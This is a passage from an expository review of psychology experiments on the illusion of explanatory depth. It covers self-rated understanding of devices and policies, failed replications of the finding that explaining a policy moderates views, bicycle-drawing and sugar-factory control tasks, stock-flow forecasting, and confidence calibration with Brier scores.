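People may not have to fail at an explanation before they lower their ratings. In *Reflecting on Explanatory Ability*, Johnson, Murphy and Messer (2016) report nine experiments on how people rate their understanding after briefly considering how well they could explain something step by step, with each step causing the next. This reflection reduced overestimation almost as much as writing a full explanation did, and took a twentieth of the time.

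The shortcut worked this well only for complex objects. Johnson and colleagues conclude that reflection leads people to judge quickly how complicated an object is. A person who thinks for a few seconds about a helicopter may realize that something must tilt the blades as they turn, and that she has no idea what. She has then noticed that an explanation would be long without trying to give one.

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people were silently explaining the object during those few seconds, and whether the question made them cautious about everything. They rejected both ideas. The difference between complex and simple objects is also evidence against general caution, which should lower ratings of a can opener as much as ratings of a helicopter.

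Meyers and colleagues suspect that repeated rating could account for much of the effect of reflection, as it did for part of the drop in their own control groups. It may explain some of the effect, but it probably isn't the main cause, because repeated rating alone gives no obvious reason why the complexity of the object should matter. Wilson and Marsh stress that reflection lowered ratings less than a written explanation did in two of the nine experiments. Writing therefore seems to add something, though less than one would expect if people had to fail at explaining before they could notice the gap in their understanding.

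These results may also explain why Rozenblit and Keil's warning about the coming test reduced the drop in ratings but didn't eliminate it. A person who has been warned knows that she will have to explain a zipper, but the warning doesn't direct her to think about the steps.

### How long the correction lasts

Wilson ran a second experiment to find out whether people regain their confidence. In the first session, 133 students rated twelve devices, explained six, and rerated those six. They came back seven to ten days later and rated the devices again. Their ratings of the devices they had explained were slightly higher than at the end of the first session but still well below their initial ratings. Wilson left out ratings of any device that a student had looked up between sessions.

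In the second session, students also rated devices they had explained before, devices they had only rated before, and six new ones, such as a bicycle and a washing machine. Before any further explaining, the average ratings were 3.13, 3.04 and 2.91, with no significant difference. So any effect that lasted the week was not specific to the devices students had explained. The students may have become humbler about their knowledge of household devices in general, or stricter about what a 5 means.

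When the students explained devices a second time, their ratings of the familiar ones fell again, by 0.20 points for those they had explained before and 0.34 for those they had only rated. Ratings of the new devices fell by 0.09, which was not significant. Wilson suggests that these ratings had little room left to fall. If so, a small drop can mean that people have already become modest about their understanding, and an experimenter who tests the same people repeatedly would be wrong to conclude that the illusion has disappeared for washing machines.

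Wilson takes the lasting change as evidence that people had really reassessed their knowledge. However, the experiment lacked a group that rated the devices in both sessions without explaining any. If people tend to rate their understanding higher the first time they are asked, such a group might also give lower ratings a week later. Until someone runs that control, the experiment shows that ratings stay lower for about a week, but not that explaining keeps them lower.

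### Explaining public policies

The best-known extension of this research concerns politics. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) proposed that people hold extreme views on policies partly because they think they understand them. If so, failing to explain a policy should lower people's ratings of their understanding and also make their views more moderate. Later experiments have produced very different results for these two predictions.

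In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and a higher retirement age. Each person explained two of them. Average ratings of understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45, about as large a drop as Meyers and colleagues later found for devices.

Fernbach and colleagues asked people to rate each policy from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour) and measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint, so a rating of 1 or 7 scores 3 and a rating of 4 scores 0. Average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 after people gave explanations. Some people might have softened their views only to seem reasonable after a poor explanation, so a second group stated their views just once, after explaining. That group averaged 1.19, also lower than the first group's 1.41 before explaining. This check applies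 only to views, because everyone rated their understanding twice.

In the second experiment, 47 people explained how policies work and 65 listed reasons for their own positions. Someone can oppose a flat tax as unfair to the poor without being able to trace how it would affect anyone's income. Ratings of understanding fell in both groups, but they fell more among the people who gave explanations. Only that group's positions became less extreme. This comparison is stricter than one with a copying task, since both groups thought hard about the policy and rated themselves twice. It supports the idea that tracing a mechanism has an effect beyond that of thinking about the topic. However, the difference between the groups in extremity was almost exactly at the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

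In the third experiment, people received a 20-cent bonus, which they could keep, turn down, or give to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people with the strongest views, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons. The analysis included 92 people.

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. They preregistered all three replications, recording their plans before collecting the data. Ratings of understanding fell after explanations, as in the original experiments, but views did not become more moderate, and none of the key effects reached statistical significance.

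A failed replication can mean that an effect doesn't exist or that it is smaller than first reported. Crawford and Ruscio used the small telescopes method, which tests whether the new result is so small that the original study, with its smaller sample, could hardly have detected it. Only one of the effects passed this test. The 2013 data therefore give little reason to think that explaining moderates people's views, though it may still moderate some people's.

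FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 2013 study, one by Crawford and Ruscio and a larger one from 2023 by Walker and colleagues. It marks both as failed. Walker and colleagues found more extreme positions among people who had spelled out their understanding of a policy. The label "failed" applies to the claim about moderation, not to the drop in ratings, which Crawford and Ruscio did find. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, an MIT thesis, also found the drop, in a much larger sample than earlier experimenters had used.

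Whether failing to explain a policy moderates a person's view of it may depend on what the view is based on. Someone who supports a carbon price because he expects it to cut emissions cheaply has a reason to doubt it when he can't explain how it would do so. Someone who supports it because he thinks polluters ought to pay for the harm they cause can fail just as badly and keep his view, because it never depended on the mechanism. Fernbach and colleagues themselves note that people's reasons can draw on values and general principles that require little knowledge. Experiments that mix both kinds of supporters, or policies that people support for different kinds of reasons, could therefore produce inconsistent results.

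Explaining a policy might make people more willing to listen to others even if it doesn't change their views, but the evidence conflicts. In an earlier experiment described by Meyers and colleagues, people learned what most economists, or most members of the public, thought about an economic issue. After trying to explain something, people moved more toward the economists than toward the public, even when they had explained something irrelevant, such as how a helicopter takes off. The MIT thesis tested whether a persuasive argument would have more effect on people who had first tried to explain the policy, and found that it had less. People who have just discovered the limits of their knowledge may be more willing to defer to experts but less willing to accept an argument they don't feel able to judge.

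## Tests of whether people can predict what a change will do

Self-ratings don't measure what people can do, so some researchers have tested performance instead. They have had people complete a drawing of a device, keep a simulated system at a target state, or predict what a system will do. Prediction tasks come closest to testing Woodward's criterion for understanding, which is knowing what an intervention would change.

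### Drawing a bicycle

In *The Science of Cycology*, Lawson (2006) gave people a sketch of a bicycle without its pedals, chain and part of its frame, and asked them to draw the missing parts. She then asked them to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from four pictures of each, to check that mistakes did not come merely from poor drawing. Before and after these tasks, they rated their knowledge of how bicycles work from 1 to 7.

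On an ordinary bicycle, the pedals turn a toothed wheel between the two road wheels. A chain connects it to a smaller toothed wheel at the centre of the back wheel, so pedalling drives the back wheel. The front wheel only rolls and steers.

Lawson counted three kinds of error that would keep a bicycle from working properly. Some people drew a bar of the frame joining the front and back wheels. The front wheel then could not turn to the side, and the rider would soon fall over, because people balance a bicycle partly by steering. Others put the pedals outside the chain, where they would spin without driving anything, or at the centre of the front wheel, as on a child's tricycle, which would make the chain useless. The most common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned the handlebars.

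| Group | People | Frame error | Pedal error | Chain error | Any drawing error | Any error in choosing pictures | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 12% | 7% | 36% | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Non-experts with a hint | 94 | 23% | 11% | 50% | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Lawson told the second group that their drawing ability didn't matter and that they should think about what the pedals and chain do and how a rider steers, but this hint didn't help. The group's higher error rate seems to come mostly from its larger share of women, who made about three times as many errors as men in both groups of non-experts. Differences in experience with bicycles did not fully explain the gap between men and women.

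Most of the non-experts rarely or never cycled, but nearly all had learned to, so they could presumably ride a bicycle even if they could not place its chain. When Lawson let another 58 non-experts look at a real bicycle during the test, only 16 percent made a drawing error, a rate not significantly worse than the experts'. This fits Rozenblit and Keil's idea that people mistake what they can see in a device for what they know about it.

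About half of the non-experts drew a bicycle that would not work, but their average rating of their own understanding fell by only 0.1 points in one experiment and 0.2 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. Meyers and colleagues found drops of about the same size in people who had merely copied out a description of a bedroom. An experimenter who had only Lawson's ratings would have concluded that these people had little or no illusion about bicycles.

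One likely reason is that people did not have to notice their mistakes. A person who struggles to explain a zipper runs out of things to write, but a person who draws a bicycle chain around both wheels may finish the drawing without noticing the error. Large errors and a large drop in ratings are therefore separate findings, and each needs its own evidence.

The errors alone don't prove that people overestimated themselves, because a rating of 4.2 out of 7 is a modest claim. People who rated themselves higher also tended to make fewer errors. Among non-experts, the correlations between errors and the ratings made before the test were about 0.4 in size, so the ratings accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in errors.

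Lawson's test also measures whether people know where the parts go, which is not quite the same as whether they can predict what the parts would do. One participant wrote afterward, "I did not think long enough about the front wheel turning." This person knew that front wheels turn, and surely that chains don't stretch, but had not put the two facts together. Some people who misplaced the chain might have caught the mistake if Lawson had asked them what would happen to it in a left turn. Some who placed it correctly may have done so only because they remembered what a bicycle looks like.

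### Running a sugar factory

In the best-known experiments on controlling a system, people manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they decide how many workers to employ, see how much sugar the factory produces, and try to bring production to a target. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports that practice made people significantly better at controlling such systems but no better at answering questions about them.

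The factory follows one rule, which the players don't see:

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Here Pₜ is this turn's production in thousands of tons, Wₜ is this turn's workforce in hundreds, and Pₜ₋₁ is production on the previous turn. Both quantities run from 1 to 12, and a result outside that range becomes the nearest value inside it. On about two thirds of turns, the computer also moves production up or down by 1,000 tons at random.

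Suppose the factory has just produced 6,000 tons of sugar and the player hires 900 workers. Leaving out the random part, production is 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. If the player keeps the same 900 workers, production then falls by half, to 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons. To bring production down from 12,000 tons to around 9,000, the player has to hire more workers, which few people would guess from knowing about real factories. Hiring 1,000, for example, would give 8,000 tons.

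After the game, participants answered what-if questions such as this one: if the factory has 600 workers and is producing 6,000 tons, what will it produce with 900 workers? Berry and Broadbent found that people who controlled the factory better tended to answer worse. The correlation averaged −0.31 across ten conditions, although only one of the ten correlations was statistically significant by itself. Some psychologists took this as evidence for two separate kinds of learning, one of which people cannot put into words.

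In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) offered a simpler explanation, that the questions did not match the task. The rule covers 144 combinations of workforce and previous production. Good players soon get near the target and stay there, so they see only a few combinations. Poor players swing between extremes and see many more. The questions came from the whole range, so good players often had to answer questions about situations they had never been in.

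To test this, Buchner and colleagues had 38 students play two rounds of 30 turns each. In the second round, students who hit the target more often had seen fewer different combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and students who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly (0.37). Overall, students correctly answered 56 percent of the questions about combinations they had seen in the game and 39 percent of those about combinations they had not.

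Experience of more combinations is not the whole explanation, though. In a second experiment, people who had to reach a new target in every round went through about 40 different combinations, compared with 31 for people who kept the same target. Buchner and colleagues expected the people with changing targets to answer more questions correctly, but they answered fewer, about 8 out of 24 compared with nearly 10. Perhaps they met each combination too rarely to remember it.

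The objection weakens the case for a separate, wordless kind of learning, but it doesn't undermine the more practical point that someone can keep a system near its target while knowing little about how it behaves at other levels. A manager who has held production at 9,000 tons for a year has a good record but very little evidence about what would happen at 3,000.

People can also do well by following a rule that has nothing to do with how the system works. Five of the 38 students said they had kept the workforce at about 900 because the target was 9,000 tons. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who did this on every turn, whatever the factory produced. On average, these players landed within 1,000 tons of the target on 10.3 of 30 turns. The students did so on about 8 turns in the first round and 9 in the second.

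Without the random part, 900 workers would make production swing between 12,000 and 6,000 tons and never reach the target. The rule succeeds only because the random changes sometimes bring production close to 9,000 tons, where 900 workers is the right number. So people can score well on control and appear to understand a system when they are following a crude habit that suits it.

### Bathtubs, shops and inventories

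A player in the sugar factory sees the result of each decision and can correct the next one, while a forecaster must work without this feedback. John Sterman and his colleagues have studied how people forecast very simple systems. Each system has a single stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down, and flows that add to it or take from it. In a bathtub, the water is the stock, the tap supplies the inflow, and the drain takes the outflow.

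In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave students at the MIT Sloan School of Management a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the amount in the tub over time. In the easier version, the tub starts with 100 litres and loses a steady 50 litres per unit of time. The inflow alternates between 75 and 25 litres per unit of time, switching every four units. The tub therefore gains 25 litres per unit for the first four units, reaching 200 litres, then falls back to 100 over the next four.

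About a fifth of the students did not show the water rising whenever more came in than went out. Nearly two fifths got the size of the change wrong. In a harder version, in which the inflow rose and fell gradually, more than half failed to show the water rising and falling at the right times, and only 28 percent correctly related the flows to the steepness of the curve. (Some students received the same problem as a story about cash in a bank account.)

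Another of their problems is closer to what a manager would want to know. A firm makes 10,000 widgets a week, sells them all, and keeps 50,000 in its warehouse. In week 5, orders suddenly rise to 11,000 a week and stay there, but the firm needs four weeks to change its production. The task is to predict how production will change.

For four weeks the firm ships 1,000 more widgets a week than it makes, so the warehouse loses 4,000. If production then rises to 11,000, it matches orders but never refills the warehouse. Production has to overshoot orders, for instance by running at 12,000 a week for four weeks, before it settles at 11,000. Only 44 percent of the students drew any overshoot, and 89 percent drew graphs in which the widgets added back to the warehouse did not equal the widgets lost.

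The system has only one stock, so its complexity can hardly be to blame. Perhaps people simply read graphs badly. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* raises this possibility, arguing that tasks built on axes and curves may have hidden how much people really understood. Two kinds of evidence bear on it, and both come from Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*

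Cronin and colleagues showed 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Nearly all of them could read the graph, since 96 percent could say when the most people entered and 95 percent when the most left. But only 44 percent could say when the most people were in the store, and 31 percent when the fewest were. The store fills for as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at minute 13, where the two curves cross. Twenty-nine percent chose minute 8, when the store was filling fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock, such as the number of people in the store, goes up and down in step with its flows.

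The next experiment used a 12-minute version of the problem, and some students got no graph. Instead, they read a text stating how many people entered and left the store each minute, such as nine entering and eight leaving in the first. Over the first seven minutes, 12 more people enter than leave, and over the last five, 24 more leave than enter. Students could solve the problem by adding and subtracting small numbers, yet only 47 percent of those who read the text found when the store was fullest, and 42 percent when it was emptiest. Results were similar for a table of numbers. Students given bar charts did best, at 69 and 55 percent, but not significantly better than those given line graphs. The format may matter a little, but many students still answered wrongly when they had no graph to read.

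Cronin and colleagues also tried to rule out laziness as the cause of the errors. They told 32 undergraduates that they could leave as soon as all their answers were right and would otherwise have to stay for an hour. On the first try, 16 percent knew when the store was fullest. The experimenter then marked the wrong answers, but only four of the 27 students who had missed this question got it right on the second try. By the sixth attempt, 81 percent had found the answer, some of them perhaps by elimination, and nobody improved after that.

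Most of these people can surely fill a bathtub at home without flooding the floor, despite the errors in their graphs, because they can watch the water and turn off the tap when it is high enough, without forecasting anything. They are more likely to go wrong when the result arrives too late to correct, as it does for the firm that needs four weeks to change its production.

### Explaining and intervening come apart

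A player in the sugar-factory game can keep production near its target without being able to say how the factory works. People can also describe a system correctly and still fail to predict what it will do. One student in the bathtub experiment, who had a doctorate in physics, wrote correct equations in the margin for the net flow (inflow minus outflow) and the amount of water (the sum of that flow over time). The student then drew a curve that bore no relation to the answer. A rater who saw only the equations would have judged the student's understanding excellent.

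Lawson, a regular scuba diver, tells a similar story about herself. Before a night dive, she swam to a boat to fetch lead weight belts for herself and two friends. She knew that lead belts make a diver sink and that she could only just float wearing her own. She put hers on, took one of the others in each hand, slipped into the water and went straight to the bottom of the harbour. She had known enough to predict this but didn't, although she could easily explain it once she had dropped the spare belts and reached the ladder.

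How well someone explains a system is therefore only weak evidence of whether they will foresee the effects of a change. Asking for predictions is a better test, but error rates don't show how confident people were in their answers. In the department store experiment, 17 percent of the students wrongly said that nobody could tell from the graph when the store was fullest, but they did not claim to know the answer. Students who chose minute 8 may have been certain or may have been guessing, and only those who were certain overestimated their understanding.

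### Scoring confidence in what-if questions

Researchers can distinguish confident mistakes from guesses by measuring calibration. When well-calibrated people say they are 90 percent sure of an answer, they are right about 90 percent of the time.

Suppose an engineer has reviewed the card-payment program described earlier. A researcher asks her 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether some customers would pay twice if someone cut the wait from thirty seconds to two. She is 90 percent sure of ten answers and 60 percent sure of the other ten. She gets six right in each group of ten.

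Her average confidence is (10 × 90 + 10 × 60) / 20 = 75 percent, which amounts to expecting 15 right answers out of 20. She got 12 right, or 60 percent, so her overconfidence is 15 percentage points. She got 6 of the 10 answers right at each confidence level, so all of her overconfidence comes from the answers she rated at 90 percent.

The Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used, combines confidence and accuracy answer by answer:

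Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between confidence, a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1. Squaring the difference makes confident mistakes score much worse than hesitant ones. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90 percent confidence and 0.36 at 60 percent. A right answer scores 0.01 at 90 percent and 0.16 at 60 percent.

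The squared errors for her ten answers at 90 percent add up to 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30. Those for her ten answers at 60 percent add up to 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40. The total is 5.70, and dividing it by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.285.

If she had given the same answers but said 60 percent every time, she would have scored 0.24. If she had said 50 percent every time, which amounts to admitting that she had no idea, she would have scored 0.25. Her actual confidence ratings earned her a worse score than either. Her "90 percent" answers contained the same share of mistakes as the others, so a colleague who trusted them more would have been misled.

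Measuring only overconfidence can miss this kind of problem. The table compares her (Reviewer A) with two other imaginary reviewers, who also give ten answers at 90 percent confidence and ten at 60 percent. The last column shows what each reviewer would have scored if she had given her overall accuracy as her confidence in every answer.

| Reviewer | Right at 90% | Right at 60% | Overconfidence | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
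|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 15 points | 0.285 | 0.24 |
| B | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 points | 0.255 | 0.1875 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 points | 0.165 | 0.1875 |

B and C both get 15 answers right with an average confidence of 75 percent, so neither is overconfident on average. But B is most confident where she is most often wrong, while C is more confident in the answers she gets right. Only C scores better than she would have by giving the same confidence for every answer. If both approved a risky change at 90 percent, C's approval would be far more reliable.

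Twenty questions is a small sample, but someone who really is right 90 percent of the time would get six or fewer out of ten only about once in 80 tries, so A's result is unlikely to be bad luck if the questions are independent. Questions about one program often are not independent. If A wrongly believes that the bank rejects duplicate charges, that one belief could produce all four of her confident mistakes.

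A fair test would also draw its questions from the changes that engineers make to such programs, including the rare harmful ones. If the questions covered only ordinary use, a reviewer who had never seen the system away from its target, like the good sugar-factory player, would score higher than their understanding warrants.

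## Experiments on why people overrate their understanding

Reviewer A's confident mistakes show that she overestimated her understanding of the payment program, but not why. To find a cause, psychologists have to vary something, such as the wording of a question, and see whether people's ratings change.

When people are randomly assigned to groups, the groups have about the same knowledge on average. If one group then rates its understanding higher, the extra confidence can't come from extra knowledge. The difference doesn't show which group's ratings are more accurate, though, and many of these experiments never test what people know.

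### Thinking about use instead of mechanism

Anyone who has clicked a ballpoint pen knows how to use it, but the mechanism is less familiar. In a typical pen, the button pushes a toothed plastic collar forward, against a spring, along grooves in the barrel. Once the collar clears the grooves, its slanted teeth make it turn slightly. When the thumb lets go, the spring pushes the collar back against the ridges between the grooves, so the tip stays out. The next click turns the collar further, and it slides back into the grooves, retracting the tip. If people think of clicking when they first rate their understanding, and of the collar only when they have to explain the pen, they will rate their understanding lower afterward.

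Zemla and Corral tried to change what people had in mind when they rated their understanding of a device. In their first experiment, 329 students rated how well they understood 41 devices, each shown in a photograph. Half of the students saw whole devices. The others saw the parts, for example a car with its hood open or a stapler in six pieces. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for devices with their parts exposed. The average was higher for the whole device in every case except the spray bottle, which the two groups rated almost the same.

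Nobody in this experiment explained anything or rated the same device twice, so neither a failed explanation nor a repeated question can account for the difference. But a photograph of the parts may both make a student think about the mechanism and show her parts she didn't know were there. If she sees the inside of a sewing machine and recognizes almost nothing, she has good reason to rate her understanding lower.

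The second experiment therefore used no pictures. Another 381 students rated the same devices, and two of the three groups also judged a true-or-false statement alongside each one. One group judged statements about purposes, for example that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Another judged statements about mechanisms, for example that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. None of the statements concerned the 41 devices. Ratings averaged 4.84 in the group that judged mechanisms, 5.10 in the group that judged purposes, and 5.11 in the group that judged no statements.

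The difference of 0.26 points is less than a quarter of the difference in the first experiment. Much of the earlier effect may therefore have come from seeing unfamiliar parts, although the statements may also have reminded people of mechanisms less strongly than the photographs did. The group that judged no statements gave nearly the same ratings as the group that judged purposes. This would be expected if people think about use by default, but Zemla and Corral warn against concluding much from the lack of a difference.

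The statements about mechanisms were also harder. Students who had just guessed at many of them may have lost confidence in general, which would lower their ratings for reasons unrelated to mechanisms. Zemla and Corral have some evidence against this. The devices whose ratings fell most when students saw the parts also tended to fall most after statements about mechanisms (a correlation of 0.32), whereas a general loss of confidence should have lowered ratings of all devices about equally. But the correlation is weak and compares two different sets of students. Zemla and Corral propose a better check, which is to give people difficult mathematics problems and see whether their ratings of devices fall as much.

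These results seem to conflict with Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people rate their understanding higher for devices with more visible parts. If seeing the mechanism lowers people's ratings, a bicycle should get lower ratings than a television. Zemla and Corral answer that devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, so people may rate their understanding of televisions lower because televisions are harder to understand. They avoid this problem in their experiment by showing the same device with its mechanism visible and with it hidden.

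Both findings could also be right. Most people have seen a bicycle's chain many times, but few have seen a stapler taken apart. People may feel that they know how a device works when they see familiar parts, and realize that they don't when the parts are unfamiliar.

Confusing how to use something with how it works can't explain the illusion about tides or earthquakes, which people don't operate. In Rozenblit and Keil's studies, people's ratings of their own understanding fell somewhat less for natural phenomena than for devices, and the difference just missed the conventional threshold for significance. They concluded that this confusion was a small factor in people's overconfidence about devices.

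Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found that the drop in people's ratings of their understanding after they try to explain a device depends partly on how the rating question is worded. Eighty-three students went through the usual training and rated their understanding of fifteen things, then explained two of them, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some rated their understanding in general, as in the original experiments, while others rated how deeply they understood the physical and mechanical workings. The more specific wording reduced the drop by about 0.6 standard deviations. The drop shrank for the zipper and disappeared for the pump.

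The wording had a significant effect for each item separately. The combined analysis appears to treat each student's two ratings as if they came from different students, which makes its result look more certain than it is. Everyone had seen the training examples, so the results still suggest that the training doesn't fully determine which kind of understanding people rate. Meyers and colleagues gave participants a similarly specific instruction and still found a drop, so the confusion is unlikely to be the only cause.

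### Thinking about things in the abstract

Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla proposed a broader explanation in *Missing the Trees for the Forest* (2010). People can think of a pen abstractly, as something to write with, or concretely, as a ball that rolls ink onto paper. Someone who thinks of it abstractly may not notice which details of how it works she doesn't know.

In one experiment, Zemla and Corral asked some people to rate how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others to rate how well they understood how the parts of a pen enable it to work. The second question produced lower ratings, which also dropped less after people tried to explain the pen. The word "parts" makes people think more concretely and also directs them to the mechanism. The result therefore supports both the idea that people overrate their understanding because they think too abstractly and the idea that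 they do so because they overlook the mechanism.

Another experiment comes closer to separating the two. Before the usual procedure, people wrote about either why or how they do certain things, such as getting dressed, driving a car or backing up a computer. Writing about why is meant to make people think abstractly, and writing about how is meant to make them think concretely. Those who wrote about how later showed a smaller drop in their ratings, but the two groups' first ratings were not significantly different.

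This weakens the evidence for the theory, because if the first ratings were about the same, most of the difference in the drop must have come from the second ratings. People who had been thinking concretely may have written better explanations or judged their explanations less harshly. Either would make the drop smaller even if they had not started with a more accurate idea of their understanding.

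Zemla and Corral offer two reasons why the first ratings may not have changed. Writing about how to drive a car means describing a procedure, which people can do without thinking about what happens in the engine. The usual training may also have already made clear what kind of understanding to rate, regardless of people's frame of mind.

### Relations between the parts

People may also know more about a mechanism than they manage to write down. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that this makes people rate their understanding too low after writing an explanation. They expected people to explain a zipper better after comparing it with similar things, because comparison can draw attention to how the parts work together.

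Some of the students described what the item looked like before explaining it. Others first listed similar things, such as buttons, Velcro and staples for the zipper, and wrote about how each resembled and differed from the item. Contrary to expectation, the comparison made the drop larger, by about 0.45 standard deviations, mainly because of the zipper.

Many students had written only that all these things hold something together, without saying how. The comparison may have made them realize how much a good explanation would have to include. It was also more demanding than describing a zipper's appearance, so it may have discouraged them. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz conclude that the explanations remained shallow, but they had only the students' own ratings. Independent raters could have judged whether the comparison improved the explanations even as it made the students more critical of them.

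People may be satisfied with shallow explanations partly because a few connected steps feel complete. Korman and Khemlani, in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, had people act as teachers and grade explanations of things such as an invented machine called a Zindo. In one explanation, releasing a valve causes the Zindo to engage a pump, and engaging the pump causes it to narrow an aperture. Other explanations contained the same number of causal statements, but instead of a chain they gave two separate causes of one event or two separate effects of one cause.

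In the second experiment, fifty people rated the completeness of explanations from 1 to 5. Causal chains averaged 3.26, compared with 2.83 for two causes of one event and 2.64 for two effects of one cause. In the first experiment, chains with two links averaged 3.56, compared with 2.71 for a single link. Adding a link made an explanation seem more complete, even though the explanation left out how a valve could engage a pump.

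"The slider pushes the teeth together, and the teeth hold the cloth" is a chain of this kind, so it may feel like a complete account of a zipper. Korman and Khemlani's experiments make this explanation of the illusion plausible but do not test it, because they did not ask people to rate their own understanding.

### Reflection, distraction and memory

Some people may overrate their understanding because they tend to accept the first answer that comes to mind. The cognitive reflection test measures this tendency with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In one version, soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. Many people answer that the crackers cost 50 cents. The correct answer is 25 cents, because if the crackers cost 50 cents, the soup would cost $4.50 and the total would be $5.

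Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues gave people this test in *Explanation Fiends and Foes* (2013), a set of studies about consumer products. High scorers overestimated their understanding of the products less. They also tended to want detailed explanations of how a product works, while low scorers felt they understood a product better after a less detailed explanation.

Christian Gaviria and Javier Corredor found a similar relationship in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, an experiment with 255 college students. The students rated how well they understood eight events in Colombian history, then explained one of them and rated their understanding of it again. Ratings fell by an average of 0.99 points. The drop was about a third of a point smaller for each right answer on the three-question reflection test, so the expected drop was about one point smaller for someone with three right answers than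 for someone with none.

The evidence from devices is less consistent. In Zemla and Corral's first experiment, students who did well on the reflection test gave their understanding lower ratings, but in the second there was no such relationship. All these experiments also measured habits people already had, so those who score well may also differ in education, intelligence or willingness to take a questionnaire seriously, and any of these could make their ratings more accurate.

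To test whether reflection itself matters, Gaviria and Corredor tried to vary how much people reflected by occupying their memory during the first ratings. Students under a heavy load had to remember a pattern of four squares in a grid and two nonsense syllables, and had four seconds to rate each event. Students under a light load had to remember a line of three squares and could take as long as they liked. Ratings then dropped 0.35 points more under the heavy load, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .06). The result is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one.

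Students who did worse on the memory task had larger drops in their ratings, with correlations of −0.23 in one group and −0.26 in the other. Gaviria and Corredor suggest that a heavier load interferes with memory and makes people's first ratings less accurate. But they call this analysis exploratory because they could randomly assign the load but not how well each student coped with it. The memory score also included attention checks, so inattentive students might have scored worse and given careless first ratings even if the load had no effect on their judgement.

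### What people feel they ought to know

A person may also claim to understand something because she thinks she should. In experiments published in 2021, Gaviria and Corredor found that self-rated understanding dropped more for historical and social topics that people considered more desirable to understand. The relationship held after the researchers allowed for how familiar the topics were and people's general tendency to present themselves favourably.

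*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a 2024 paper, did not reproduce a larger drop in self-rated understanding for topics that people consider more desirable to understand. Half of the students explained an event from a list of four that an earlier group had considered more desirable to understand, such as the founding of the FARC guerrillas. The others explained an event from a less desirable list, which included American funding of Plan Colombia. Ratings fell 0.08 points less for the more desirable topics, the opposite of the prediction, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

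This was a weak test because the two lists differed little in desirability. Students' average ratings for them were 4.76 and 4.26 on a seven-point scale. One event on the less desirable list, the alliances between politicians and paramilitary groups, scored higher than two events on the other list. In addition, students gave these ratings after explaining the events, so someone who had explained an event badly might have decided that it wasn't very important to understand.

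Even a clear difference between the lists would not have shown that desirability caused it, because the events also differed in other ways. An experimenter could instead keep the topic the same and tell only some people that everyone ought to understand it. If feeling obliged to know something makes people overrate their understanding, those people's ratings should start higher and drop more.

The 2024 data also bear on Rozenblit and Keil's idea that people overrate their understanding of mechanisms because they rarely practise explaining them. Self-ratings fell about half a point less among students who had taken courses in Colombian history than among the others. Practice may have helped, but students were not randomly assigned to these courses, and those who chose them may already have been better at judging what they knew.

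### Knowledge that other people have

Most people can rely on a locksmith to know how locks work. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested whether people also count some of what others know as their own knowledge. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), they described invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock or a weather system with helium rain. They told people either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that scientists did not yet understand it, but gave nobody an explanation. The table shows people's average ratings of their own understanding on a seven-point scale, as reported in Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016).

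| Experiment | People | Scientists understand it | Scientists understand it but must keep it secret | Scientists don't understand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 2.42 | – | 1.79 |
| 2 | 106 | 1.93 | 1.77 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 257 | 2.10 | – | 1.90 |

The second experiment added phenomena that scientists understood but could not discuss because the explanation was a government secret. Scientists' understanding raised people's ratings of their own understanding only when the explanation was available. This suggests that people were not merely inferring that anything scientists understand must be fairly easy to grasp, since secrecy should not have affected that inference.

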